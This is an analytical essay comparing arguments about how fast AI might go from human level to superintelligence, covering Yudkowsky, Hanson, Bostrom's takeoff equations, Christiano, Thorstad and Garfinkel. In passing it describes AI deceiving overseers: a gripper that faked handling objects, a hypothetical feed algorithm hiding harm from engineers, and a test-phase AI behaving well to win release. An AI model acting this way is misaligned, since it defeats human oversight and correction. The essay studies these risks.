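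Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, later offered a different picture. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski had objected that a genius working alone can't do much. MIRI's 2017 *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* argued that he should think of an AI in a server farm as many Einsteins, possibly one per machine, rather than one colossal Einstein. Whatever one of them learned would pass quickly to the rest. This is still one project, and the Einsteins might all want the same thing, but it no longer requires one big mind to outperform many smaller ones.

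The basement scenario also includes a sudden arrival. In what Yudkowsky called the "major nightmare scenario", programmers create a mind that is duller than they are but much faster. It begins to improve itself, climbs to the level of a very clever human, learns how intelligence works and then shoots upwards (pp. 273–274). The AI passes through human level partway through this climb. Yudkowsky allowed that programmers might instead push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability, but he thought this less likely and said it would count somewhat against him (p. 275).

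The feedback argument doesn't establish the sudden arrival. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay that takes Yudkowsky's 2008 posts as the classic statement of the view, points out that an AI somewhat below human level might already speed up research a little, so progress would accelerate before AI reached human level as well as after. A sudden arrival requires self-improvement to go abruptly from useless to powerful, and Yudkowsky's support for that was mainly the comparison with chimpanzees and the jumps described in *Hard Takeoff*.

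### How much depended on it

Near the end of the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky listed his positions without defending them. One was that his core argument "does not require one-week speed" and would also work for a two-year takeoff (p. 403). Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that they were still talking about a local takeoff, and that people had kept secrets for two years before (p. 408). So his argument didn't need a takeoff within weeks, as long as one project stayed ahead and others couldn't stop it.

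Yudkowsky didn't think that shared growth would save anybody, either. If thousands of AIs rose together and none of them cared about people, he expected them to agree to cut slow and defenceless humans out of the system (pp. 357, 384). Hanson disagreed, because he thought the AIs would rely on the same laws and institutions that protected humans to keep the peace among themselves. Yudkowsky believed the danger would remain even if he was wrong that takeoff would be fast, or wrong that it would be local.

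Yudkowsky's remedy was less secure, because it makes most sense if the first superintelligence determines the outcome. He wanted "careful crafting of the first superintelligence" (p. 285), with guarantees that its values would survive every change it made to itself. In a shared takeoff, getting the first one right would help much less, and developers, insurers and regulators might be able to test systems and slow development, as Hanson expected (p. 353).

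Critics are therefore right that Yudkowsky held the view, but he didn't just assume it. He stated it openly, gave reasons for expecting takeoff to be both fast and local, and defended both claims against Hanson. Hanson told the Jane Street audience that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right and that somebody should be working on it, but that they disagreed about how large the chance was (p. 438). In 2014 he raised much the same doubts about Bostrom's book.

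Yudkowsky later put less weight on recursive self-improvement. In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet described the theory of a "seed AI", a first system slightly cleverer than people that would design better systems and leave humanity behind almost at once. Yudkowsky's reply, which *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes, was that this was more or less what he had meant when he coined the term in 1998. By 2017 he preferred to talk about "capability gain", meaning how much more powerful a system becomes with more resources and further optimization, and he saw recursive self-improvement as only one contribution to it. His example was Go, where programs had recently improved very fast without rewriting themselves.

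## Bostrom's argument about speed and Christiano's slow takeoff

Bostrom devoted his fourth chapter to how long a machine would take to go from roughly human ability to radical superintelligence (pp. 62–77). He treated the date of the first human-level machine as a separate question, noting that a person could think such a machine was very far off and still expect superintelligence to follow quickly (p. 62).

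Bostrom stated his conclusion more strongly near the start of the chapter than at the end. He first wrote that a takeoff "will likely be explosive" (p. 65), and later that a fast or medium takeoff looked more likely but a slow one "cannot be excluded" (p. 77).

Speed mattered to Bostrom because it would determine how much people could do. In a slow takeoff, governments could negotiate treaties and universities could train new kinds of experts. Most safeguards prepared beforehand would be obsolete, because people would have found better ones along the way. In a fast takeoff, Bostrom wrote, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost" (p. 64). At best, someone might manage a simple act planned in advance, such as opening the case that holds a president's nuclear codes.

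For a moderate takeoff, Bostrom imagined digital workers flooding the labour market over several years, laid-off people protesting until governments raised unemployment benefits, and small groups gaining far more influence than they would in calmer times (p. 65). He considered a moderate takeoff one of the likelier outcomes, and it is very different from a machine conquering the world overnight.

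### Why improvement might get easier

In Bostrom's formula, a takeoff speeds up if the system becomes easier to improve (lower recalcitrance) or if more effort goes into improving it (higher optimization power), and he gave reasons to expect both.

Recalcitrance often rises over time, because people make the easiest improvements first. Bostrom thought it was fairly high for the non-machine routes to superintelligence. Extra food doesn't make well-nourished people smarter, and genetic selection has to wait for children to grow up. Organisations are very hard to improve, and he didn't expect even radical reform of them to produce anything faster than a slow takeoff (pp. 66–67). His case for an intelligence explosion therefore applies only to machine intelligence.

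Bostrom argued that machines differ because improving one that already works may be easier than building it. His clearest example is whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a particular person's brain. To make the first copy, a project might need a hall full of industrial scanning machines. To improve it, programmers could add neurons to one region and see what happened (p. 68). He expected these easy gains to run out eventually (p. 69).

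Bostrom was less sure about AI that programmers design themselves. If only one key insight were missing, its discovery might take an AI from below the human level to far above it in one jump (p. 69). Progress might also go unnoticed. Suppose a program contains a general reasoner and a set of specialised methods, and always uses whichever gives the better answer. The reasoner could improve quickly without any visible effect until it overtook the specialised methods. The whole program would then improve at the reasoner's pace (pp. 69–70).

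A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* objected that the hidden reasoner shows only how people might mistake low recalcitrance for high, since the reasoner was easy to improve all along. The commenter also thought a single missing insight could hold up any technology, but that this seldom happens on a large scale. Both objections seem right. Bostrom himself concluded only that recalcitrance would be low in at least some possible circumstances (p. 70).

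Bostrom added that a system could improve quickly even if nobody found better algorithms, for instance by learning more. He imagined an AI that read with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of TextRunner, a program of the time that processed 500 million web pages. Within a few weeks it would have read the whole Library of Congress and become at least weakly superintelligent (p. 71). A system could also run on more computers. A project whose program ran on one PC could multiply its computing power thousands of times for a million dollars, and custom chips might multiply it by another ten or a hundred (pp. 72–73). He called such a reserve of computing power a hardware overhang.

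Another comment on *Superintelligence 6* asked why the developers would have left these resources unused. An AI that could read at enormous speed would surely have read most of the Internet before reaching human level, and a project that gained from cheap hardware would have bought it earlier. Someone replied that a weaker AI might be unable to use a library, but admitted that one would then have to explain why the AI suddenly became able to understand it. Reading a library is also a one-off gain, after which the machine needs some other way to keep improving.

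### Why effort might rise

Bostrom argued that the takeoff could be fast even if recalcitrance stayed constant or rose moderately, as long as effort grew quickly enough (p. 73).

Bostrom expected effort to grow both before and after crossover. Until crossover, people would do most of the work, and a machine that reached human level would attract money, researchers and computers, especially if its arrival surprised the world. After crossover, the machine would do most of the work itself, and he thought its ability might in some scenarios double within seconds (p. 74).

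Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014) tests the part of Bostrom's argument about money on one technology, renewable energy. Government funding for it in the richer countries rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis. Grace compared the funding with several measures of progress in the field and found surprisingly little relationship, with some of the progress curves almost straight. One quick comparison can't settle much, and she said she hadn't looked further, but it is a reason not to assume that a rush of investment would speed up AI research by any particular amount.

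### An explosion in eighteen months

Bostrom put the feedback into equations in a boxed passage (pp. 75–77). Total effort, O, is the sum of what the system, its project and the rest of the world contribute:

O = O(system) + O(project) + O(world)

To keep things simple, he assumed that the system spends all its intelligence, I, on improving itself, so that O(system) = I.

Bostrom first assumed that recalcitrance is constant and that all the effort to improve the system comes from the system itself. Its intelligence then grows exponentially, like the value of Yudkowsky's reinvested bond.

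He then let recalcitrance fall. Suppose people apply a constant effort, c, and the system's capacity doubles every 18 months. Bostrom took that figure roughly from Moore's law, the historical doubling of computing power per dollar, combined with progress in software (p. 76). Constant effort can keep up a steady doubling only if each unit of intelligence becomes easier to add as the total grows, so he set recalcitrance at 1/I. When the system's own effort is added, the equation becomes:

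dI/dt = (c + I) × I

At crossover the system contributes as much as everyone else, so I = c. Let x be the system's capacity as a multiple of its capacity at crossover, and count t in months from that moment. Then:

dx/dt = c × x × (1 + x)

An 18-month doubling under human effort alone means that c = ln 2 / 18, or about 0.0385 a month. Integrating from x = 1 gives the time the system needs to reach any multiple:

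t = 18 × log₂(2x / (1 + x))

| Capacity, as a multiple of capacity at crossover | Months after crossover |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 15.5 |
| 100 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | just under 18 |
| Infinite | 18 |

However large x becomes, 2x / (1 + x) never reaches 2, so t never reaches 18 months. Bostrom gave 7.5 months for the first doubling, 17.9 for the thousandfold gain and 18 for the point where the equation breaks down. A real system would run into physical limits before then (p. 76).

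Bostrom's own illustration of an explosion therefore takes a year and a half from crossover, which makes it a moderate takeoff. The last tenfold gain in the table takes only about a week, but by then the system has been improving mainly through its own efforts for well over a year.

But a takeoff starts at the human level, and Bostrom didn't say how far below crossover that is. If the system's capacity grows tenfold between the human level and crossover, the same equation gives a takeoff of just over five years. Hundredfold growth gives ten years, on the edge of the slow band.

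The result depends even more on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stops falling at crossover, the thousandfold gain takes about thirteen and a half years instead of eighteen months. If recalcitrance keeps falling but people work at a constant rate without the machine's help, it takes fifteen years. In this example, self-improvement greatly shortens the time only because recalcitrance also keeps falling.

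Bostrom offered the example "for illustration only". He claimed only that feedback after crossover tends strongly to make a takeoff faster than it would otherwise be (p. 77). That is hard to deny, but such a takeoff can still last for decades.

### How far away is crossover?

Grace set out the chapter's argument in ten steps. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. Growth in intelligence equals effort divided by recalcitrance.
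2. Recalcitrance will probably fall or hold steady when AI reaches human level.
3. Effort will rise after AI reaches human level.
4. The ratio of effort to recalcitrance will stay high until crossover.
5. Either a high ratio is enough to produce explosive growth before crossover, or crossover is close.
6. So human-level AI will reach crossover within minutes to years.
7. After crossover, effort will climb faster and faster.
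8. Recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence.
9. So the system will get from crossover to superintelligence within minutes to years.
10. So human-level AI will probably become superintelligent within minutes to years.

Grace supplied steps 4, 5 and 8 herself. She didn't think the argument held, at least as she had stated it, and she considered step 5 the most controversial.

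She used Google to illustrate why crossover might be distant. Suppose the company makes searching the Internet ten percent faster. Its employees may spend half a percent of their working time on searches, so they save 0.05 percent of their working time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Google uses its own product, but the feedback is tiny. To approach crossover, it would have to supply most of what its employees need to work, perhaps by also driving their cars and organising their thoughts.

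Hanson, who had argued against a local takeoff in 2008, reviewed Bostrom's book in 2014. As Grace noted, he again doubted that one project could quickly match the capacity of the world. He argued that the rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can to write better software and shares many of its tools. A project gains no advantage over its rivals if better software helps everybody write still better software, and it gives up income from selling its discoveries if it keeps them to itself. Hanson compared the idea to somebody in the year 1000 hearing that industry is coming and will involve iron and coal, and picturing a blacksmith forging an industry for himself.

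Hanson also complained that Bostrom gave no argument for expecting such an explosion and assumed readers would find it likely enough. That goes too far, because most of the fourth chapter gives reasons to expect rapid growth. Hanson described the book's premise as a takeover within a few weeks, although Bostrom's conclusion allows for years. But Hanson also asked how one project could out-innovate everyone else, and that question exposes much the same gap as Grace's fifth step.

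Bostrom had part of an answer. To reach crossover, a system has to outdo only the effort that goes into improving that system, and most of the world's talent is busy with other things (p. 75). If two hundred engineers maintain the system, it might need to do only their work, not that of the whole software industry. But the project may also depend on outside chips, tools and published research, which count as the world's contribution. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* similarly argued that a very large project could grow very fast and still never reach crossover, because it would do most of its business with the rest of the economy.

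### Thorstad on sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputed the growth claims themselves. He granted for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines might come close to the human level, but argued that no one had shown that their intelligence would then keep accelerating through many orders of magnitude.

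Thorstad's main reason is that ideas usually become harder to find. He compared research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where people catch the easy fish first. A cleverer researcher may find ideas faster, but the remaining ones still get harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty newly approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad also pointed to bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process can go infinitely fast and the last tenth can't go any faster, the whole process speeds up only tenfold.

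He accepted that several of Bostrom's scenarios were plausible. Programmers probably could improve the first brain emulation quickly, and a machine probably would gain from reading more. But he thought Bostrom had inferred too much from them, because a burst of easy gains doesn't mean that gains will continue. He added that the Library of Congress is already part of humanity's stock of knowledge and has advanced humanity only to a limited extent. This last objection is weaker than the rest, because no one has read the whole library, and Bostrom claimed only that a machine that had would be at least weakly superintelligent.

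Thorstad's most specific criticism concerns Moore's law. Bostrom's eighteen-month explosion assumes that roughly constant effort had produced a steady doubling. Thorstad replied that the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He concluded that recalcitrance had been rising rather than falling, and that a corrected version of Bostrom's model wouldn't produce even exponential growth.

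Bostrom conceded in an endnote that investment and staff in the chip industry had grown, and that Moore's law alone would not give an 18-month doubling after adjusting for that growth. He thought the figure became more plausible once software progress was included (p. 274).

The eighteenfold rise in research effort also weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies capacity about three million times, so each unit of capacity came to take far less effort to add. To match those two figures, recalcitrance in Bostrom's model should fall as 1/I^0.8 instead of 1/I. The solution to the equation then becomes infinite about 23 months after crossover instead of 18.

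Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on a separate claim, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad cited a survey in which exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains at chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. If intelligence rises by an equal step each time hardware doubles, recalcitrance has not fallen but risen eighteenfold, because the same step now takes eighteen times the effort.

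The chess and Go results are linear in rating points but exponential in odds, because players' ratings are logarithmic by design. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 points about a hundred to one. Bostrom had left open how to measure intelligence, so his model doesn't settle which scale is right, and Thorstad can't refute it just by choosing the other one. The burden of proof still falls mainly on Bostrom, because he predicted an explosion.

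Near the end of the chapter, Bostrom conceded much of this. He wrote that the shape of the recalcitrance curve was not yet well understood, and that nobody knew how hard it would be to improve the software of a human-level machine. Hardware might not help much either, because the first such machine might come from a large project that already ran on expensive supercomputers and couldn't cheaply add more, and Moore's law might have ended by then. For these reasons he wouldn't rule out a slow takeoff (p. 77). He and Thorstad disagree about how likely an explosion is, but neither calculated a probability.

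### Slow by Christiano's definition

Christiano defined "slow takeoff" in terms that people could check against economic statistics. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, his definition requires "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, output should double over eight years before it doubles over two.

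Christiano's slow takeoff is slow only compared with a fast one. It would still be the fastest economic change in history, and even faster change would follow. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year. In the half-century before Bostrom's book, world output doubled about every sixteen years (p. 2).

Bostrom timed one machine's climb from human level. Christiano's definition concerns the order of two doublings in the output of the whole world, and the first of them may be over before any machine reaches human level. Four imaginary histories show how the labels can come apart:

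| What happens | In Bostrom's sense | In Christiano's sense |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI doubles world output in four years. A machine then reaches human level, and superintelligence follows two years later. | Moderate | Slow |
| Weaker AI doubles world output in four years. A machine then reaches human level, and superintelligence follows three days later. | Fast | Slow |
| Weaker AI hardly affects output. Superintelligence comes two years after human level, and output then doubles within a year. | Moderate | Fast |
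| Machines take thirty years to climb from human level to superintelligence, but the law keeps them out of most jobs until the last year, when output doubles. | Slow | Fast |

Citing Christiano's forecast is therefore not enough to refute Bostrom's, because Christiano could be right about the economy and superintelligence could still arrive three days after human-level AI.

AI can grow smoothly and still produce a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, which counts a takeoff as slow only if world output doubles over a four-year period before the first one-year doubling. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an economy where this happens because AI begins as a very small part of the whole. Suppose AI accounts for a thousandth of world output and quadruples every year, while the rest of output stays constant. After three years the world is only about six percent richer. The first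 one-year doubling begins about eighteen months later, when output is only half again as large as at the start, so no four-year doubling has come first. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects more generally to using world output as a proxy for the speed of a takeoff.

Forecasters still use both senses, though some now distinguish the takeoff speed of AI's capabilities from that of its effects on the world, which removes most of the confusion. Under Christiano's definition, which is still in use, a forecaster who expects superintelligence within a few years may call the takeoff fast simply because weaker AI would have no time to double the economy first.

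### The years before human level

Sammy Martin's *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020) shows the remaining disagreement by adding a second curve, in red, to Bostrom's diagram of the takeoff. Bostrom's curve rises at a fairly constant slope until the machine reaches human level, then steepens there and again at crossover. Martin's curve accelerates steadily from the beginning because weaker AI helps with research. Once machines are superhuman, the two curves are about equally steep.

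If the problem is equally hard in both cases, the red curve also reaches human level sooner, so a "slow" takeoff of this kind brings powerful AI earlier.

Christiano agreed with Bostrom about much of what comes afterwards. In an interview that Martin quotes, he said that people working on AI safety broadly agreed that progress would probably have exploded by the time human-level AI existed. "The main disagreement is about what happens in advance of that," he said. He wasn't certain about that earlier period either. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff, as he defined it, about a one-in-three chance.

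Christiano expects steady acceleration because he thinks people can usually build a slightly worse version of something slightly earlier. Martin illustrates this with guns, which were at first worse than crossbows and improved through many separate inventions. His counterexample is the nuclear bomb, which doesn't explode at all until several breakthroughs are combined. Researchers at MIRI thought general intelligence might resemble the bomb in this way. Martin found little evidence for such a threshold but thought the question hard to judge before anyone had built a general intelligence.

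Whether progress is continuous affects how developers might keep AI under control. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, people could use trusted systems to supervise their successors. Martin thought this might work even in a very rapid takeoff, as long as progress was continuous. After a large jump in capability, the trusted system would be too far behind its successor to supervise it.

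It is less clear that Bostrom was committed to the corners in his diagram. He introduced it as a schematic that left out complications (p. 62), and his equation for the eighteen-month explosion gives a smooth curve. Well before crossover, the doubling time is nearly 18 months. It gradually shrinks to about 13 months, then 10.5 for the last doubling before crossover and 7.5 for the next. If the system is still below human level during the early doublings, the result looks much like Martin's red curve.

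In the chapter, Bostrom doesn't forecast how much AI would change the economy before it reached the human level. He says only, in an endnote, that a fast or medium takeoff would be possible even if progress towards that level had been slow (p. 274). Christiano was describing a period that Bostrom had mostly left out of his argument about speed.

### "Fast" and "fast or medium"

Bostrom argued for a rapid takeoff, but he assumed parts of the argument. He never showed that crossover would come soon after human level, or that recalcitrance would stay low for long enough afterwards.

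Bostrom wrote that "a fast or medium takeoff looks more likely" (p. 77), so "fast" alone is a poor summary of his conclusion. That range runs from minutes to years, and he didn't say which end he favoured. Thorstad correctly reports the range as "fast or moderate" but says Bostrom called it highly likely, which is stronger than the book's wording. Critics who say that Bostrom expected a takeoff within days leave out the medium takeoff, which is half of his forecast and contains his only dated example.

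Bostrom's use of the word "explosive" encouraged the mistake. He applied it to any takeoff quicker than a slow one, so it covers both a machine that transforms itself within hours and an upheaval that lasts several years. A reader who remembered the word but forgot the definitions would naturally think of the faster case.

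## Garfinkel's objection: human-level AI arriving suddenly in a little-changed world

Christiano's main disagreement with Bostrom was about the years before human-level AI, and Garfinkel later focused his criticism on those years. He had not yet singled them out in his 2018 talk, where he described a standard disaster scenario in which, over some short period, one system becomes much more capable than every other system and every human. This could mean a leap up to the human level, a leap far beyond it, or both at once.

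In his notes on discontinuities, Garfinkel treated sudden emergence and an explosive aftermath as separate hypotheses that people often discuss as one. In the interview that Lempel and colleagues published in 2020, he aimed his first objection only at sudden emergence. In the scenario he described, AI brings some useful products, such as self-driving cars and programs that diagnose diseases from images, but doesn't change the world much. Then, over perhaps a day or a month, somebody ends up with a single system that is neither much better nor much worse than a person at any particular mental task. He called this the brain-in-the-box scenario, a phrase he borrowed from Yudkowsky.

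Lempel asked whether the phrase also covered the explosion that was supposed to follow. Garfinkel said he mostly meant the arrival of human-level AI, and granted that writers had discussed the later jump to superintelligence "pretty extensively". His objection was that they had given reasons why a machine with human abilities would soon far surpass humans, but had often assumed without argument that such a machine would arrive suddenly.

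### Gradual routes to human-level AI

Garfinkel described two other ways AI might develop. In the first, which he called smooth expansion, AI systems learn to do a few more human tasks every year. Individual systems also handle a wider range of tasks, plan further ahead and work more independently. Eventually one of them can do everything a person can, but by then it may have been better than people at most things for years, and many other powerful systems already exist.

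Suppose human work consists of a hundred tasks, AI catches up with people at five of them every year, and its performance at each task then doubles every two years. When it catches up at the last five, it is about thirty times as good as people at a typical task and about seven hundred times as good at the first five. The first system to match people at every task would therefore have abilities that hardly resemble a person's, and it would arrive after about twenty years of upheaval.

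Garfinkel took the second possibility from Drexler, who thought specialised systems might do most of the work and very general ones might never matter much. At the time of the interview, researchers still found it easier to train a separate program for each Atari game than one program that played them all well. Garfinkel suspected that the future would most likely involve a mixture of more and less general systems, and that the transition would be gradual in some way but very hard to describe.

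Lempel suggested that the jump might instead come once one AI contributed more to AI research than all the others combined. Garfinkel answered that a jump must already have happened for such an AI to exist. This is more of a problem for a local takeoff than for an explosive one, because many systems could speed up research together without any of them being far ahead.

### Noticing failures early

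Garfinkel thought gradual progress would be safer, mainly because people would foresee the problems. He compared the sudden arrival of human-level AI to the proof of a theorem, which might come tomorrow or in fifty years. Progress in computer hardware is much easier to forecast, and nobody expects computers to become ten thousand times faster overnight. He conceded that foreseeing a problem doesn't solve it, as climate change shows, but he thought people were much better off with a warning.

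People would also see small versions of a failure before large ones. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues about a robotic gripper, trained in simulation, that had learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be handling the object. If a training method tended to produce deceptive systems, developers would see clumsy tricks like this in minor products, try remedies and learn which still worked on better systems. They could also use their existing AI to help check the next system.

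In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* (2020), Garfinkel argued that gradual progress would involve countless training runs over several years. An accidental catastrophe would then happen only if methods that looked promising produced systems willing to kill everyone, and nobody noticed until one of those systems was able to do it. He doubted both, but said his doubt about the second depended closely on his expectation of continuous progress. He called sudden emergence "one of the biggest cruxes" in how worried people should be. He estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at between 0.1 and 1 percent.

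A reader called Ofer pressed Garfinkel on deception. Ofer imagined that the algorithm that chooses what people see on Facebook learns to keep them online by making them depressed, but stops whenever an engineer might notice. Garfinkel replied that a system trained on short browsing sessions wouldn't acquire long-term aims, and that any move towards wider schemes would be noticeable before it became dangerous. Ofer answered that Facebook has good reason to train for long-term engagement. Ofer thought the main question was whether an AI would do something alarming before it was clever enough to know that it shouldn't, and that nobody could be very confident either way.

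Ofer's point implies that gradual progress gives people a warning only if AI passes through a stage when it can deceive them but can't yet hide that it is doing so. A sudden arrival would probably skip that stage, but even with gradual progress, the stage might not last long enough to be useful.

### Weaker AI in Bostrom's book

Bostrom had already imagined a gradual scenario in which people notice small failures and draw the wrong lesson from them (p. 117). In his story, AI systems "become gradually smarter" over years and decades, and come to run trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a drone fires on civilians. People demand better systems, engineers supply them, accidents become rarer, and everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. Meanwhile, a group of researchers tests a general AI in a closed environment. It behaves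 well, and they take this as a good sign, although an AI with harmful goals would also behave well if it understood that good behavior would get it released.

Bostrom therefore described a world that weaker AI had changed before the takeoff, and he used it to argue that early failures might not protect anyone. It is less clear whether the economy in this story counts as transformed. The weaker systems drive and fly, but he doesn't say that they have taken over most jobs or much of science. They also don't help anyone build or check the general AI, which still starts as a separate project in a laboratory. In Garfinkel's smooth expansion, systems of every intermediate kind would have come between the weaker systems and the general AI.

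The chapter on takeoff speed mostly leaves out a world already changed by weaker AI. In Bostrom's diagram, the takeoff starts when a machine reaches the human baseline, which is the ability of a representative adult with the information and tools available in a developed country. He fixed this baseline at its 2014 level, even if people became more capable afterwards (pp. 62–63). That is a reasonable way to label an axis, but it hides the change Garfinkel was asking about. If weaker AI had already made everyone ten times as productive, a machine could begin its takeoff far less capable than the people around it, and the diagram would look the same.

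Several other passages come closer to sudden emergence:

- Somebody could probably write the first self-improving AI on an ordinary computer, and it was "conceivable—though unlikely" that somebody would soon discover how (pp. 35–36).
- A single missing insight might carry an AI from below the human level to far above it (p. 69).
- Effort would rise most steeply if human-level AI "takes the world by surprise" and a small project suddenly attracted worldwide attention (p. 74).
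- The last critical breakthrough might come from "a single individual or a small group" (p. 83).

Bostrom stated all of these as possibilities. On the same page as the small group, he allowed that AI might need a very large research programme and depend on decades of work by scientists all over the world. He thought a small team had a better chance if the AI turned out to be a simple system based on a few principles than if it had many parts that people had to tune to work together. He expected brain emulation to be limited to large, well-funded projects.

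The passage about surprise doesn't assume a surprise either, because Bostrom expected a project to attract money and researchers anyway as its promise became clear. A breakthrough by a small group also doesn't imply a little-changed world, since five people could finish the first fully general AI in a country where machines already did most of the work.

Garfinkel's version of the paperclip story is more sudden than Bostrom's original. In Garfinkel's telling, the machine appears on the doorstep, a detail that isn't in Bostrom's book. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer is an AI "designed to manage production in a factory" (p. 123), which could easily have had decades of less capable predecessors. Garfinkel presented the story as a classic toy example and may have been repeating it as people commonly told it.

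### Improvements nobody had made yet

Bostrom's argument for a fast takeoff supports Garfinkel's objection better than any of these passages. Part of that argument depends on a machine reaching human level before AI has read the available text or used the spare hardware. Grace commented in 2014 that such untapped gains are large only if AI appears fully formed at human level.

Suppose an imaginary laboratory, Harrow, writes a human-level program that runs on a thousand-dollar computer. Harrow can give it a thousand times the computing power by the end of the week for a million dollars. Now suppose Harrow has instead sold weaker versions for ten years, buying more hardware whenever this made them better. The program then reaches human level on machines that already cost a million dollars, and the next thousandfold increase costs a billion.

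AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) makes the same point about hardware, and a similar one about copying. Once a developer has built one human-level AI, it can quickly run a great many. Copying can make an existing jump in progress larger, but it's hard to see how it could create one. Anyone can copy an audio player too, and a new one doesn't transform the world, because it replaces a slightly worse one that everybody already has.

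The rush of new investment would also be smaller if AI were already one of the world's largest industries. The feedback after crossover doesn't depend on how human-level AI arrived, since a machine that does most of the work of improving itself will improve faster either way. But in Bostrom's example, that feedback takes about eighteen months. Dropping the assumption of sudden emergence therefore removes much of the support for a takeoff within days, but less of the support for one over a few years.

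So Garfinkel's objection is partly right about *Superintelligence*. Bostrom never argued that human-level AI would probably arrive suddenly, but some of his reasons for expecting the fastest takeoffs hold only if it does. His wider case depended less on a sudden arrival, because he expected the danger to remain even if the takeoff was moderate and, in the story about trucks and drones, even after years of useful AI.

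### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts examined how likely sudden emergence is, which is a separate question from whether Bostrom relied on it, by looking at how other technologies had developed. It measured each jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. By this measure, chess programs made a jump of a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years seemed rare. The researchers had verified about five, and the cases they had documented included nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors.

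They excluded things that appear for the first time. When a company makes its first scooter, the number of scooters of that brand goes from zero to one. By this measure, that is infinitely many years of progress, but it hardly changes how people travel.

AI Impacts then reviewed eleven arguments that AI would be an exception, and found none of them convincing. One was the comparison between humans and apes, which Yudkowsky had also used. The researchers replied that evolution hadn't been selecting for the things humans now do so well, such as developing theories. If it had been, there might have been animals with brains the size of a chimpanzee's that could do much of what humans do, only somewhat worse. (Garfinkel said that a careful comparison between human evolution and AI development was the kind of argument most likely to change his mind.)

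Another argument was that intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm, so whoever found it would leap ahead. This is close to Bostrom's idea of a missing insight. AI Impacts answered that people had invented many simple things before and large jumps were still rare, so anyone making this argument would have to show that intelligence was unusually simple even compared with other inventions.

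The researchers also considered the intelligence explosion. They noted that each step is only a little faster than the last, so it isn't strictly a jump, and that it might start well before anyone recognised AI as human-level in general. Feedback loops are common, but they rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate the world. AI Impacts knew of no strong reason to expect this one to be different, though it called the whole question open.

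The low starting rate is open to dispute. A commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* looked at a sample of 50 technologies and found that big jumps were much more common than the 5 percent discussed there, though the commenter added that one of the examples, the story about the printing press, was probably wrong. The count also depends on the measure used. AI Impacts observed that nuclear weapons were a jump in explosive power for their weight, but not obviously in value for money.

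Garfinkel put the chance of a very large jump, like the one in the classic arguments, below 10 percent, though he called the number somewhat made up. He saw at least a one-in-three chance that the pace of change would eventually become radically faster than today's. He expected the acceleration to be fairly smooth, as it had been over the past few centuries, so that people could adapt as it went on.

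### Replies from Elverlin and Martin

Soren Elverlin, in *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* (2020), objected that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticised are not in *Superintelligence* or the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate. His written post doesn't list them; he made his case in 80 minutes of video for a reading group. He also complained that an interview is a poor format for this kind of criticism because the speaker doesn't cite the passages he is attacking.

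Elverlin's complaint about references is fair, but it has limits here, because a critic who says a writer left a premise unstated can't cite a passage that states it. Yudkowsky does state the premise, since his "major nightmare scenario" includes a sudden arrival. Elverlin's objection therefore defends Bostrom better than Yudkowsky against the charge of assuming sudden emergence.

Elverlin also picked out an exchange in the interview in which Lempel asked why specialised systems that were very good at science wouldn't quickly lead to human-level AI, given that some of them would be very good at programming AI. Garfinkel, using computer chips as an example, answered that the staff of a company like Intel do many different jobs, and that if machines took these over a few at a time, there would be no single year in which science went from human work to automated work.

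Elverlin thought this answered a narrow question about programming with a broad claim about science, and Lempel agreed that he should have pushed harder. They have a point, because programming an AI takes fewer kinds of work than designing chips and building the factories to make them. But Lempel's scenario begins with machines that are already excellent programmers and play a large part in research. Even if they then built a human-level AI within a month, the world would already have changed a good deal.

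Martin replied to the interview in the discussion with listeners. He believed the abstract argument was sound and that sufficiently capable AI would make progress very fast. He thought people had taken the argument too literally in assuming that the speed-up had to come suddenly and in one particular AI. He compared the classic arguments to the early stage of a science, when researchers have a vague picture without the details, and said the mistake was to treat that picture as the whole argument.

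Martin's account fits Bostrom fairly well, since Bostrom left open how human-level AI would arrive and how many projects would take part. It fits Yudkowsky less well, because he applied the argument to a single AI himself, rather than later readers doing so, and defended that application against Hanson for weeks.

Garfinkel accepted two of the classic ideas, that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal and that most goals would give it reasons to seek power, but he thought people had concluded too much from them. He also argued that if growth is unlikely to speed up in the sudden, extreme and local way that Yudkowsky had defended against Hanson, the classic arguments contain a false premise. He didn't think the underlying worry needed that premise, though. Even if AI arrived gradually, people might build AI more powerful than themselves without noticing that its goals differed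 from theirs in some small but important way, and then be unable to stop it.

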